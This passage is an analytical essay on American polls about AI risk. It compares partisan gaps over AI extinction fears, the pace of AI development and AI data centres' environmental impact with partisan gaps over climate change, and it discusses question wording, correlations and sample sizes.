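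The people who say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity probably include more than the most worried members of each party. Some online survey respondents choose the most dramatic answer without much thought, and they may be equally common in both parties. Religion may also matter, since evangelicals, who lean heavily Republican, were more likely to agree strongly in 2023, and some of them may expect the world to end for reasons that have little to do with AI. Politico's poll shows that strong claims of doom were as common among Trump's voters as among Harris's in September 2026, but it doesn't show that carefully considered fear of AI is shared across parties.

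The same formula makes AI easier to compare with climate because it accounts for how common each answer is. The gap on extinction in the ABC poll corresponds to *d* = 0.45, and YouGov's gap on "very serious" risks to 0.63. Gallup's figures for worrying a great deal about climate, 70% and 8%, correspond to 1.93. The real distributions are unlikely to be neat bell curves, so the decimals are unreliable. Still, even after accounting for the low share of people who call extinction a high risk, the climate divide is about four times as large as the one on extinction, much as it is in percentage points.

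### Which harm the question names

In the ABC poll, the same people answered questions about several harms, each with the same "high risk" answer, so differences in the party gap between harms cannot come from different samples or answer scales.

| Called a "high risk" of AI, October 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% | +13 |
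| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% | +30 |

Majorities of both parties also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73% of all adults) and eliminate many jobs (65%). On whether AI was bad for society overall, the gap was again 16 points (63% to 47%), so the parties differed about as much over extinction as over AI in general, and much less than over inequality.

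YouGov's poll on technology had a similar pattern. Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality (70% to 44%), and the gap on discrimination was the same. Republicans were 12 points more likely to be concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%). Democrats were 9 points more likely to be concerned about technology ending the human race. The parties have argued over inequality, discrimination and moral values for decades, and people can apply those views to a new technology. Neither party has an established position on human extinction caused by technology, which may be why it divides them less.

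Wording matters a great deal even on inequality. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that more than 4 in 10 of each group (Democrats, Republicans and independents) expected AI to widen the income gap over the next five years. Fox asked voters in December 2025 what would happen, whereas Ipsos asked ten months later how great a *risk* it was. A Republican who expects the gap to widen but doesn't see that as much of a problem could answer yes to Fox and not choose "high risk" for Ipsos. The parties may also have moved apart between the two polls, but the form of the question could account for much of the difference. Questions about extinction are less open to this effect because almost nobody thinks extinction would be acceptable.

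When a question names no specific harm, respondents think of different ones. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% mentioned misinformation, and 17% doubted people's ability to control AI. That 17% is about 10% of all adults, and not all of them were describing a machine takeover. One man, for example, wrote that society would be too slow to regulate the technology.

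YouGov's 24-point gap on "very serious" risks is therefore weak evidence about catastrophe in particular. Some of the Democrats who gave that answer were probably thinking of extinction, but others may have meant jobs, inequality or students using AI to write their essays. Pew gathered its explanations about a year earlier, before the warnings of summer 2026, and respondents might well mention loss of control more often now.

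Questions about human survival also combine different ways a disaster could happen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when a Quinnipiac University poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI doing so autonomously. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about both and still think human misuse is the bigger threat. But a Democrat and a Republican who both fear an AI catastrophe may be imagining quite different events.

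### The speed of development

Many people who never think about extinction still have a view on how fast AI is changing, which may be why pollsters ask about speed so often. A question about speed is an imperfect substitute for one about danger. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican quoted in the Los Angeles Times, feared that AI could make people lazy and deprive them of personal connections, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

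At the start of June, YouGov found Democrats 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. By autumn, AP-NORC found a gap of over 20 points. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. YouGov's published margin of ±3.5 points for its whole sample implies a design effect of about 2, so with roughly 500 people in each party, the margin on its gap would be about 8 points. If AP-NORC's gap had a margin like the 5.7 points of its April poll, the margin on the difference between the two gaps would be about 10 points, which is smaller than the actual difference of at least 15 points.

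The way the polls classified leaners cannot explain the difference either. AP-NORC's April poll counted them with their party, while YouGov reported independents separately. In YouGov's poll, 66% of Republicans said AI was moving "too quickly". If a third of AP-NORC's Republicans were leaners and the rest answered like YouGov's, a total of even 54% would mean that only 30% of the leaners said so. But 59% of YouGov's independents did.

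The pollsters also handled uncertainty differently. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% saying "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's national figures, where 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Requiring an answer could widen a party gap if uncertain Republicans mostly chose "about right". But at least 9 in 10 partisans in YouGov's poll said the pace was too quick or about right, so there were few undecided partisans whose answers could widen the gap.

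The two main remaining possibilities are that YouGov's volunteers differ from AP-NORC's randomly recruited panel, or that between June and autumn Republicans grew less worried about the pace of AI and Democrats slightly more worried. A real shift is plausible because President Trump opposed calls to slow AI down during those months, but two polls by different organisations are not enough to establish it.

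Mentioning a rival country also changes the question. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of both parties, though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to advance rapidly. In the Los Angeles Times report, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. Mentioning China gives Republicans a reason to prefer speed that a simple question about pace does not, so some of the resulting party gap would reflect views about China rather than about how dangerous AI is.

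### Why these polls do not form a trend

The six gaps in the table of 2026 polls come from six different questions, in polls by four organisations. In order of date, the gaps are +9, +5, +11, +24, over +20 and +16. The apparent sharp widening in September and narrowing in October may therefore reflect differences between the polls rather than changes in opinion.

The timing of one-time polls is another problem. Pew repeats its questions about once a year regardless of the news, but media organisations tend to commission a poll on AI when it is already a big story. Politico, CBS News, YouGov and Quinnipiac all polled in September 2026, amid prominent warnings about AI and arguments in Washington over whether to slow it down. People had just heard those warnings, and many had also heard politicians respond. Such polls may overstate the usual level of worry, and could also exaggerate the party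 gap if partisans were reacting to their own side's leaders that week.

The Reuters poll of May 2023 and the Politico poll of September 2026 are the most comparable polls about AI catastrophe. Both grouped respondents by presidential vote, and their national figures were almost the same, at 61% and 63%.

| | Trump voters | Biden or Harris voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters/Ipsos, 2023) | 70% | 60% | −10 |
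| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico, 2026) | 61% | 72% | +11 |

The party gap differs by 21 points between the Reuters and Politico polls, close to the 20-point changes in Pew's question on daily life and in YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives. This makes it more likely that the reversal extends to fears of catastrophe, though the closeness of the match is partly luck, because the questions use different wording and answer scales and the groups contain different people. Reuters sorted respondents by their 2020 vote and Politico by their 2024 vote, so people who switched sides or didn't vote in 2024 may account for part of the difference.

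## Studies that measure AI worry, ideology and climate worry in the same people

Party figures don't show whether the Democrats who worry about climate change are the same Democrats who worry about AI. In Gallup's March 2025 poll, 70% of Democrats worried a great deal about climate change. In ABC's October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. These results are consistent with anywhere from 10% to 40% of Democrats holding both views. At the low end, 1 in 7 of the Democrats who worry a great deal about climate change would see a high risk of extinction, compared with all other Democrats. At the high end, 4 in 7 of them would, and no other Democrats would.

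When a survey asks the same people about both AI and climate, researchers usually summarize how the answers are related with a *correlation*, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other. If half the public worries about climate and half worries about AI, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the people who worry about climate also worry about AI, compared with 40% of those who don't.

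A party gap can be turned into a correlation too, which puts it on the same scale as the studies below. For two parties of equal size,

*r* = gap / (2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the average of the two parties' shares and the gap is a fraction rather than a percentage. Gallup's 62-point gap on climate worry becomes a correlation of 0.64 between worry and being a Democrat. Pew's 7-point gap on AI in daily life becomes 0.07, and the ABC poll's 16-point gap on extinction becomes 0.17. These figures leave out independents, who would usually bring the correlations down a little.

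### The Clearer Thinking study

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study that asked people directly how conservative or progressive they were, which is a more precise measure of their politics than party. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, ran the study in October 2025 with 403 Americans recruited through the online platform Positly. Participants saw 16 possible problems with AI, one at a time and in random order. The problems ranged from low-quality AI content to job losses, autonomous weapons and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in every field). Participants rated their concern about each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), and the study averaged the 16 ratings to measure overall concern.

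Travis M. then tested whether 12 traits predicted that average. None of the three political traits, which were how conservative a person was in general, on economic matters and on social ones, predicted overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned than others. Together, the 12 traits explained 8% of the variation between people, while 12 columns of random numbers would explain about 3% in a sample this size. Similar traits explained twice as much of the variation in Guber's scale of environmental concern in 2010.

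Conservatism did go with less concern about two of the 16 problems. *What’s scaring people about AI?*, a shorter account of the same study, gives the ranges of uncertainty:

| Concern | Correlation with conservatism | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality caused by AI | −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.13 |
| Bias and discrimination by AI | −0.16 | −0.25 to −0.06 |

YouGov found its widest party gaps on these same subjects a few months later, when it asked about technology in general. Travis M. suggests that conservatives' views on inequality and discrimination carry over to AI, and the agreement between the two surveys makes that more convincing. Fear of superintelligence had a correlation of 0.20 with spirituality and no reported correlation with conservatism.

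Travis M. concludes that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." How much the study can support that depends on how weak a link it could have detected. To have an 80% chance of finding a correlation at the usual 5% level of significance, a study of *n* people needs the true correlation to be at least about

*r* ≈ 2.8 / √(*n* − 3)

For 403 people this is 0.14, which corresponds to a party gap of about 14 points on a question that splits the public in half. If the true correlation were 0.1, the study would have had only about a one-in-two chance of finding it and about a one-in-six chance of reporting it, because the published lists for individual concerns leave out any correlation of 0.15 or less.

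The study therefore rules out a divide like the one over climate, which would have been obvious in a sample a tenth as large, but it cannot rule out a gap like the one Pew found in June 2026. The study and Pew's surveys don't conflict over the autumn of 2025, since Pew's gap was only +1 that June.

The three political measures also probably measured much the same thing, since their correlations with concern about inequality were almost identical (−0.22, −0.22 and −0.21). When an analyst puts near-duplicates into one regression, it is hard to separate their effects, and none of them may look significant even if the three together would. The separate correlations for each of the 16 concerns don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence that ideology mattered little.

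The study did not ask about climate change. It also left out AI's environmental effects, which Travis M. lists among the worries that became prominent during the survey. A person's environmental views would be most likely to influence their view of AI on that subject.

### Climate and AI on the same list

Several surveys have asked the same people about the risks of AI and climate change. The earliest with a good sample is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey, which asked 2,000 American adults about 15 global risks. According to the appendix published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), respondents on average put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45% and of a failure to address climate change at 56%. AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks. Respondents expected AI and climate change to do about equal damage, with average impact ratings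 of 2.29 for AI and 2.25 for climate change.

These averages don't show how ratings of different risks were correlated. Most of the 15 risks have about 570 to 670 ratings each, and the total is just under 10,000, so each person seems to have rated about five. If the survey software chose the five at random, between 160 and 190 people rated both AI and climate. By the formula above, researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of 0.2 or more in a group that size.

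Zhang and Dafoe found that, with other traits held equal, Democrats' support for developing AI was 0.20 standard deviations higher than Republicans'. Since the people most worried about climate tended to be Democrats, this suggests that party differences would have worked against a positive correlation between climate worry and AI worry at the time.

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and adjusted the results to represent all US adults. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, and AI came last with 4%. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI, and Rethink Priorities thought that some Republicans had picked AI in place of climate change.

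A question that lets people pick only one most likely cause of extinction is weak evidence of whether those who fear one danger also fear another. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years, and 22% said moderately likely or more. At least 18% of adults therefore took the danger from AI fairly seriously but named something else as the most likely cause.

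Allowing more picks reduces the problem without removing it. In August 2025 YouGov let people select up to three causes of extinction from a list of 11. Democrats chose climate much more often than Republicans did and AI slightly less often. The age groups, however, have the opposite pattern:

| Chose as a likely cause of extinction | Climate change | Robots or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 12% |
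| Independents | 33% | 18% |
| Republicans | 12% | 18% |
| Aged 18–29 | 49% | 21% |
| Aged 30–44 | 40% | 18% |
| Aged 45–64 | 25% | 15% |
| Aged 65 and over | 26% | 11% |

Young adults chose both climate and AI more often than older people did, even though each respondent had only three choices. The 10-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups on AI is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points, but the 6-point difference between the parties is within its margin of about 7.

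### Why "choose up to three" hides a link

Suppose everyone picks exactly three of 11 causes at random, so that picks reflect no link between one fear and another. Overall, 27% of people pick AI. Those who pick climate change have two picks left for the other 10 causes, so 20% of them pick AI. Those who don't pick climate change have all three picks for those 10 causes, so 30% of them pick AI. The limit on picks alone produces a correlation of −0.10 between picking climate change and picking AI. It could therefore completely hide a real positive correlation of about the same size between fear of climate change and fear of AI.

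The format also doesn't record how worried people are. A woman might rate her fear of nuclear war at 10 out of 10, climate change at 9, a pandemic at 8 and AI at 7, while her neighbour rates nuclear war at 4, AI at 3, an asteroid at 2 and climate change at 1. She is far more afraid of both climate change and AI, but her three picks don't include AI and his do. Anyone who saw only their picks would conclude that people who fear climate change are less likely to fear AI.

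In YouGov's poll, Democrats made fewer choices other than climate than Republicans did (about 164 per 100 people, compared with about 185), but this had a fairly small effect on the party difference over AI. If Democrats had made as many of these choices as Republicans, and AI had kept its share of them, the Democratic figure for AI would have risen from 12% to about 13.5%, closing a quarter of the gap between the parties. The rest of the gap may be chance, or it may reflect how people rank dangers against each other.

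Open-ended questions also make causes compete for places if they limit the number of answers. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British respondents to list three likely causes of extinction without prompting, 58% mentioned climate change and 9% mentioned AI, but anyone who named one had only two places left for other causes.

Questions that let people rate each danger separately are much better. In 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were about each of several possible causes of extinction. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more concerned about climate change, asteroids, alien invasion and an act of God, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. Age is therefore one reason AI worry and climate worry would go together. The age gap on dangers as different as alien invasion and an act of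 God also suggests that some people are simply more ready than others to express concern about the end of the world.

GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) also didn't make respondents choose between dangers. Across 31 countries and territories, 64% called climate change a very serious global challenge and 26% said the same of AI. But without the correlation between the two answers, we can't tell how many people gave both, and anywhere from none to all of the 26% could also be in the 64%.

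### How much of a link party would produce

A published figure for the correlation between AI worry and climate worry among Americans is hard to find, but we can work out how large it would be if party were the only thing connecting them.

Suppose that being a Democrat has a correlation of 0.6 with climate worry and 0.1 with AI worry. Suppose also that among people of the same party, the two worries are unrelated. The correlation between them is then the product of the two figures:

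0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

Climate worry predicts a person's party fairly well, but party barely predicts AI worry, so the two worries would be only weakly correlated through party alone. If half the public worried about each danger, 53% of people worried about climate would also worry about AI, compared with 47% of everyone else. A survey would need about 2,200 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, more than five times as many as Clearer Thinking had.

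The two starting figures are realistic. Gallup's gap on climate gives 0.64, and a correlation of 0.1 for AI lies between the values from Pew's question on daily life and the ABC poll's question on extinction. Using the gaps from those polls instead of 0.1 gives a range:

| AI question | Party gap | Correlation of AI worry with being a Democrat | Link with climate worry through party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
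| More concerned than excited (Pew, summer 2023) | −13 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | +7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | +16 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

In 2023, party would have made people who feared climate change slightly less likely than others to worry about AI, but by 2026 it would have made them slightly more likely to. The effect is still tiny compared with the correlation of about 0.36 that party would produce if AI divided the parties as sharply as climate does.

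A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between AI worry and climate worry in a 2026 survey would therefore not be evidence that AI had become a partisan issue like climate. Most of the correlation would have to come from something other than partisanship, such as age, distrust of large companies, or a general tendency to worry.

### A general tendency to worry

Some people worry about most things pollsters ask about. If they are asked about both AI and climate, their answers will produce a positive correlation that has nothing to do with politics.

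In the Clearer Thinking study, all 16 concerns correlated positively with each other, at an average of 0.48. People who worried about AI taking jobs also tended to worry about autonomous weapons and students passing off AI essays as their own. Travis M. reports that a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. This is almost the same finding, because if all 16 questions correlated at 0.48, the main factor would explain (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variation.

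A general tendency to worry would produce this pattern, but so would a general dislike of AI, or a habit among some respondents of choosing the high end of any scale. The study cannot separate these explanations because all 16 concerns it measured were about AI. A few questions on dangers unrelated to AI, such as earthquakes, would have helped.

Two other surveys fit the idea that the public has broad feelings about AI more than separate views on each risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios. In judging likelihood, voters linked risks that experts treated as more independent. For example, they linked misuse of AI to political and economic trouble, and that trouble to catastrophe. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities likewise found that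 people's everyday worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to be harmful overall than on whether they expected it to cause extinction.

Research on anxiety gives a rough idea of how much a tendency to worry might link AI and climate. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a correlation of 0.34 between anxiety about AI and ordinary anxiety symptoms, in a sample of 3,270. For climate, *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* reports a correlation of 0.47 with generalised anxiety among Chilean researchers who work on climate change. If general anxiety were the only connection, the correlation between AI anxiety and climate anxiety would be

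0.34 × 0.47 ≈ 0.16

*Eco-Anxiety and Mental Health*, an Italian survey of 1,051 people, found a stronger correlation, 0.57, between anxiety about the environment and general distress. Using that figure would raise the estimate to 0.19. Both this and the earlier estimate are about three times the 0.06 from party. If party and anxiety were unrelated, their effects would add up to a correlation of roughly 0.22 to 0.25.

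This calculation probably overstates the effect in American polls. The anxiety studies come from three different populations, one of which, scholars who study climate change, is not typical of other people. The climate scale used in Chile asks whether anxiety interferes with daily functioning, which overlaps with the symptoms of general anxiety. Gallup's question is much milder, and a calm person can say they worry a great deal about climate change simply because they think it is an important problem. Temperament also has less influence on climate worry in the United States because of party. Few Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, though many are presumably anxious.

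Beliefs about the end of the world are another possible connection. For the main study in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse ...*, Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia surveyed 1,409 people who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to the UCI School of Social Ecology. The researchers also asked who or what would cause the end and what would come after it. The answers helped predict how people saw economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks.

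Someone who thinks the world will end soon might well take both climate change and AI more seriously, but the effect could differ between the two. A person who expects God to end the world may see no point in cutting emissions and still regard AI as a sign that the end has come. Billet and colleagues' main study cannot show how often the two fears occur together, because each participant read about only one of the five kinds of risk (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*).

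### Data that could give an answer

*U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, from the American research organisation RAND, is the most promising source. It covers harms from AI, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The last two are particularly useful because neither party has a position on them. If supervolcano worry predicts AI worry as well as climate worry does, a general tendency to worry would be the best explanation for the link between climate worry and AI worry. If climate worry is a much better predictor, something about the environment or politics must be adding to that link.

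The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults with freely available data, is another possible source. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* uses answers from 1,074 people whom the survey asked in 2024 about AI replacing workers. The survey has also asked for decades whether the country spends too little on protecting the environment. If enough people answered both questions, researchers could test whether support for environmental spending goes with worry about AI and jobs. They could not use these questions to test whether it goes with fear of an AI catastrophe.

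Other datasets have more serious limitations:

- Gruetzemacher and colleagues have put their anonymised data online. They asked voters about many AI risks but do not seem to have asked what they thought of climate change.
- The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* reports a question on threats to humanity that lists both climate change and AI. It asked which was the most concerning, so the two compete.
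- Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project on public views of global catastrophes. The examples it gives include AI, pandemics and nuclear war, but not climate change.

Pew may be able to measure the link between AI worry and climate worry better than any of these studies. It asked members of its standing panel about climate change in the spring of 2026 and about AI in June, so it could match the answers of people who took both surveys. The AI survey's 3,488 respondents would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.05 if nearly all of them had also taken the climate survey.

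Researchers with the data could calculate the correlation between AI worry and climate worry separately for Democrats and Republicans, as well as for the whole sample. If the correlation is clear in the whole sample but disappears within each party, party explains the link. If Republicans who worry about climate change also worry more about AI than other Republicans do, the explanation must be something that varies within the party, such as age, temperament or concern about the environmental effects of AI data centres.

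## Polls on AI's environmental harm

People who worry about climate change can object to AI on environmental grounds even if they have no view on whether it will take jobs or escape human control. This is the most direct way climate attitudes could affect opinion about AI. Polls on the subject are recent, and only one question has results by party for more than one year.

### The AP-NORC question

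In September 2025, AP-NORC and the energy institute EPIC asked Americans how concerned they were about the environmental impacts of four industries. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with 29% for both cryptocurrencies and meat production and 23% for air travel.

Ben Geman of Axios gives the party figures as 49% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. According to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about all four industries, but the gap was smallest on AI. If people had answered only from their general views on the environment, the gap on AI should have been about as large as the gaps on meat and flying. Distrust of AI itself may have raised the Republican figure.

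The same survey asked whether AI would do more to help or to hurt several things over the next 10 years. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to say it would hurt the environment (37% to 28%), 7 points more likely to say it would hurt them personally, and 6 points more likely to say it would hurt the economy. The partisan gap in 2025 was therefore only slightly larger for the environment than for AI's other effects.

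AP-NORC and EPIC repeated the survey with 3,424 adults in July 2026. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that 53% were now extremely or very concerned. The share expecting AI to hurt the environment rose from 33% to 47%. According to the Associated Press's story on the poll, published by Boston 25 News as *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half, compared with about half of independents and about 4 in 10 Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had roughly doubled, to about 27 points.

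The gap between the parties probably did widen. If each party made up 38% of both samples, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 7.5 points. The 2026 shares are approximate, so that year's gap could be anywhere from about 22 to 31 points, but even 22 would be a rise of 9 points, which is more than the margin of error.

Independents seem to have moved nearly as much as Democrats. The 2025 sample was 38% Democrats, 37% Republicans and 25% independents who leaned to neither party, according to the full results from AP-NORC (2025). For the national figure to be 41%, about 36% of independents must have been highly concerned that year, the same as among Republicans, compared with about half in 2026. Concern rose even more among people aged 18 to 29, from 38% to 60%, which took them from about the same level as other age groups to the highest of any.

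### Compared with climate and extinction

Gallup provides the closest comparison with climate. In March 2026 it added "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers" to its list of environmental problems, so people rated AI and climate change on the same scale in the same interview. (Data centres are the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services.)

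| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | Worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres | 56% | 27% | +29 |
| Gallup, March 2025 | Worry a great deal about climate change | 70% | 8% | +62 |
| AP-NORC/EPIC, September 2025 | Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | 49% | 36% | +13 |
| AP-NORC/EPIC, September 2025 | Climate policy is extremely or very important | 69% | 28% | +41 |
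| AP-NORC/EPIC, July 2026 | Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | about two-thirds | about 4 in 10 | about +27 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction because of AI | 40% | 24% | +16 |

The figures on climate policy come from the University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*.

On Gallup's scale, the gap on AI data centres is less than half the gap on climate, about the same as the 28-point gap on polluted rivers and lakes, and larger than the gap on extinction. The gap on AI data centres (0.76) is also between those on extinction (0.45) and climate (1.93) by the bell-curve measure *d*.

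AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, which asked about both subjects on one scale, found a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give minimising environmental harm the same importance. However, even people who see no danger of losing human control can easily endorse it as a goal.

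Most Republicans who worry about AI's environmental impact do not seem to be thinking of climate change. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about AI data centres and 6% about climate. Even if that 6% all worried a great deal about data centres too, nearly four in five of those who did were not greatly worried about climate. They may have had water, noise or farmland in mind, or simply disliked AI.

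### Opposition to data centres

Questions about building data centres produce high opposition in both parties. They do not remove the party gap.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Opposes data centres | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | In their area | 75% | 63% | +12 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | In their community | two-thirds | half | about +17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | In their area | 69% | 54% | +15 |
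| Politico, July | Within 3 miles of home | 53% | 33% | +20 |
| Academic survey, August | In their community | 76% | 52% | +24 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | In the US | 75% | 47% | +28 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | In their community | 81% | 58% | +23 |

The Politico figures, from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, compare Harris voters with Trump voters. The researchers who ran the August poll describe it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) gives the New York Times/Siena figures by party, but TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) describes the groups as based on 2024 votes.

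Many observers have called opposition to data centres bipartisan. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, says in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* that "data centers don't have a partisan friend". In one sense, the opposition is bipartisan. In July's AP-NORC poll, about 6 in 10 adults supported limiting the number of new data centres, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Issues & Insights (2026) reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents prioritise limiting data centres' effects on electricity, water and local communities over keeping America's lead in AI.

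But the parties can differ widely even when a majority of each shares a concern. In the ABC poll, the gap between them was 23 points on local data centres and 16 points on extinction. The parties were closer on extinction, although it may seem the more partisan fear because only about a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk of it.

The gaps in the table are larger in the later polls, and the Washington Examiner reports that hostility to data centres had grown faster among Democrats. The rise from Gallup's +12 to ABC's +23 is only weak evidence of a widening gap, because Gallup interviewed only 1,000 people and the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is roughly as large as the difference itself. The New York Times/Siena question was also about construction in the country as a whole, and a Republican could want the US to build more data centres but not want one nearby. In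 the ABC poll, 53% of "MAGA Republicans" supported building more nationally, according to The Pulse of NH.

### Why water and electricity bills divide people less

Some objections to AI's use of resources hardly divide the parties. Reuters (2026) reported in June that 77% of 4,531 Americans worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Higher bills affect households of both parties, and people can resent them without accepting climate science or supporting federal regulation. Mark Thompkins, a 65-year-old Republican in rural Indiana, told Reuters, "My electric bills are high as it is."

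The word "environment", by contrast, brings up an old dispute between the parties. Someone who thinks Democrats exaggerate environmental problems has a reason to say they aren't concerned about AI's environmental impact, even if they would object to a company drawing heavily on their town's water supply. Republicans worry more about water pollution than about climate change. UPI's *Gallup poll* reports that in March 2026, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, the highest share for any environmental problem in the poll, and 6% about climate change, the lowest.

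People who oppose data centres also give different reasons depending on their party. When the New York Times/Siena poll asked opponents why, 32% mentioned water use or the environment, 21% local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI. Democrats mentioned the environment almost twice as often as Republicans, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. Infobae describes the environmental answers as concerns about climate change, but TechRadar's label for them includes water use, so many of these people may have been thinking of local water supplies.

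Many people may worry about electricity prices, but not very strongly. In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed a local data centre. When asked to explain their views in their own words, only 10% of respondents mentioned utility costs, while 28% mentioned environmental damage. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports a poll in which electricity prices were the biggest concern, but that poll gave people a list of options. People can easily agree that they don't want their electricity bill to rise, even if they would never have mentioned it themselves.

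Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found that opposition was much more closely related to worry about the environment than to worry about energy. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. Among people worried about the cost and availability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who were not worried. Concerns about bills and water can help explain why so many Republicans oppose data centres, but people's environmental views still affect how likely they are to oppose them.

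### Does environmental worry spread to fear of catastrophe?

Environmental worry might also explain why Democrats became more worried than Republicans about an AI catastrophe. Democrats might first turn against AI because of its water and energy use, and then answer every question about it more negatively, including whether it could kill everyone. This is plausible because, in the Clearer Thinking study, people concerned about one problem with AI tended to be concerned about all the others.

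The party gap on AI's environmental impact may have opened before the gap on AI in general. By September 2025, Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental impact, while in Pew's polling they had only just become more concerned about AI in general, by 1 point. The gaps on extinction came later, in 2026. However, Democrats worry more than Republicans about every environmental problem on Gallup's list, so pollsters would probably have found a gap on AI's environmental impact whenever they first asked. Without an earlier poll on that question, nobody can tell which gap opened first.

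Environmental worry could have helped to raise general concern about AI among Democrats, but it cannot have caused the fall in Republicans' concern on Pew's question after 2023. AP-NORC's figures suggest that Republicans became, if anything, slightly more concerned about AI's environmental impact between 2025 and 2026.

Environmental worry is also unlikely to account for the whole gap on extinction. Suppose that, within each party, people who are highly concerned about AI's environmental impact are *b* points more likely than others to see a high risk of extinction. If two-thirds of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are highly concerned, this adds

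(0.67 − 0.40) × *b*

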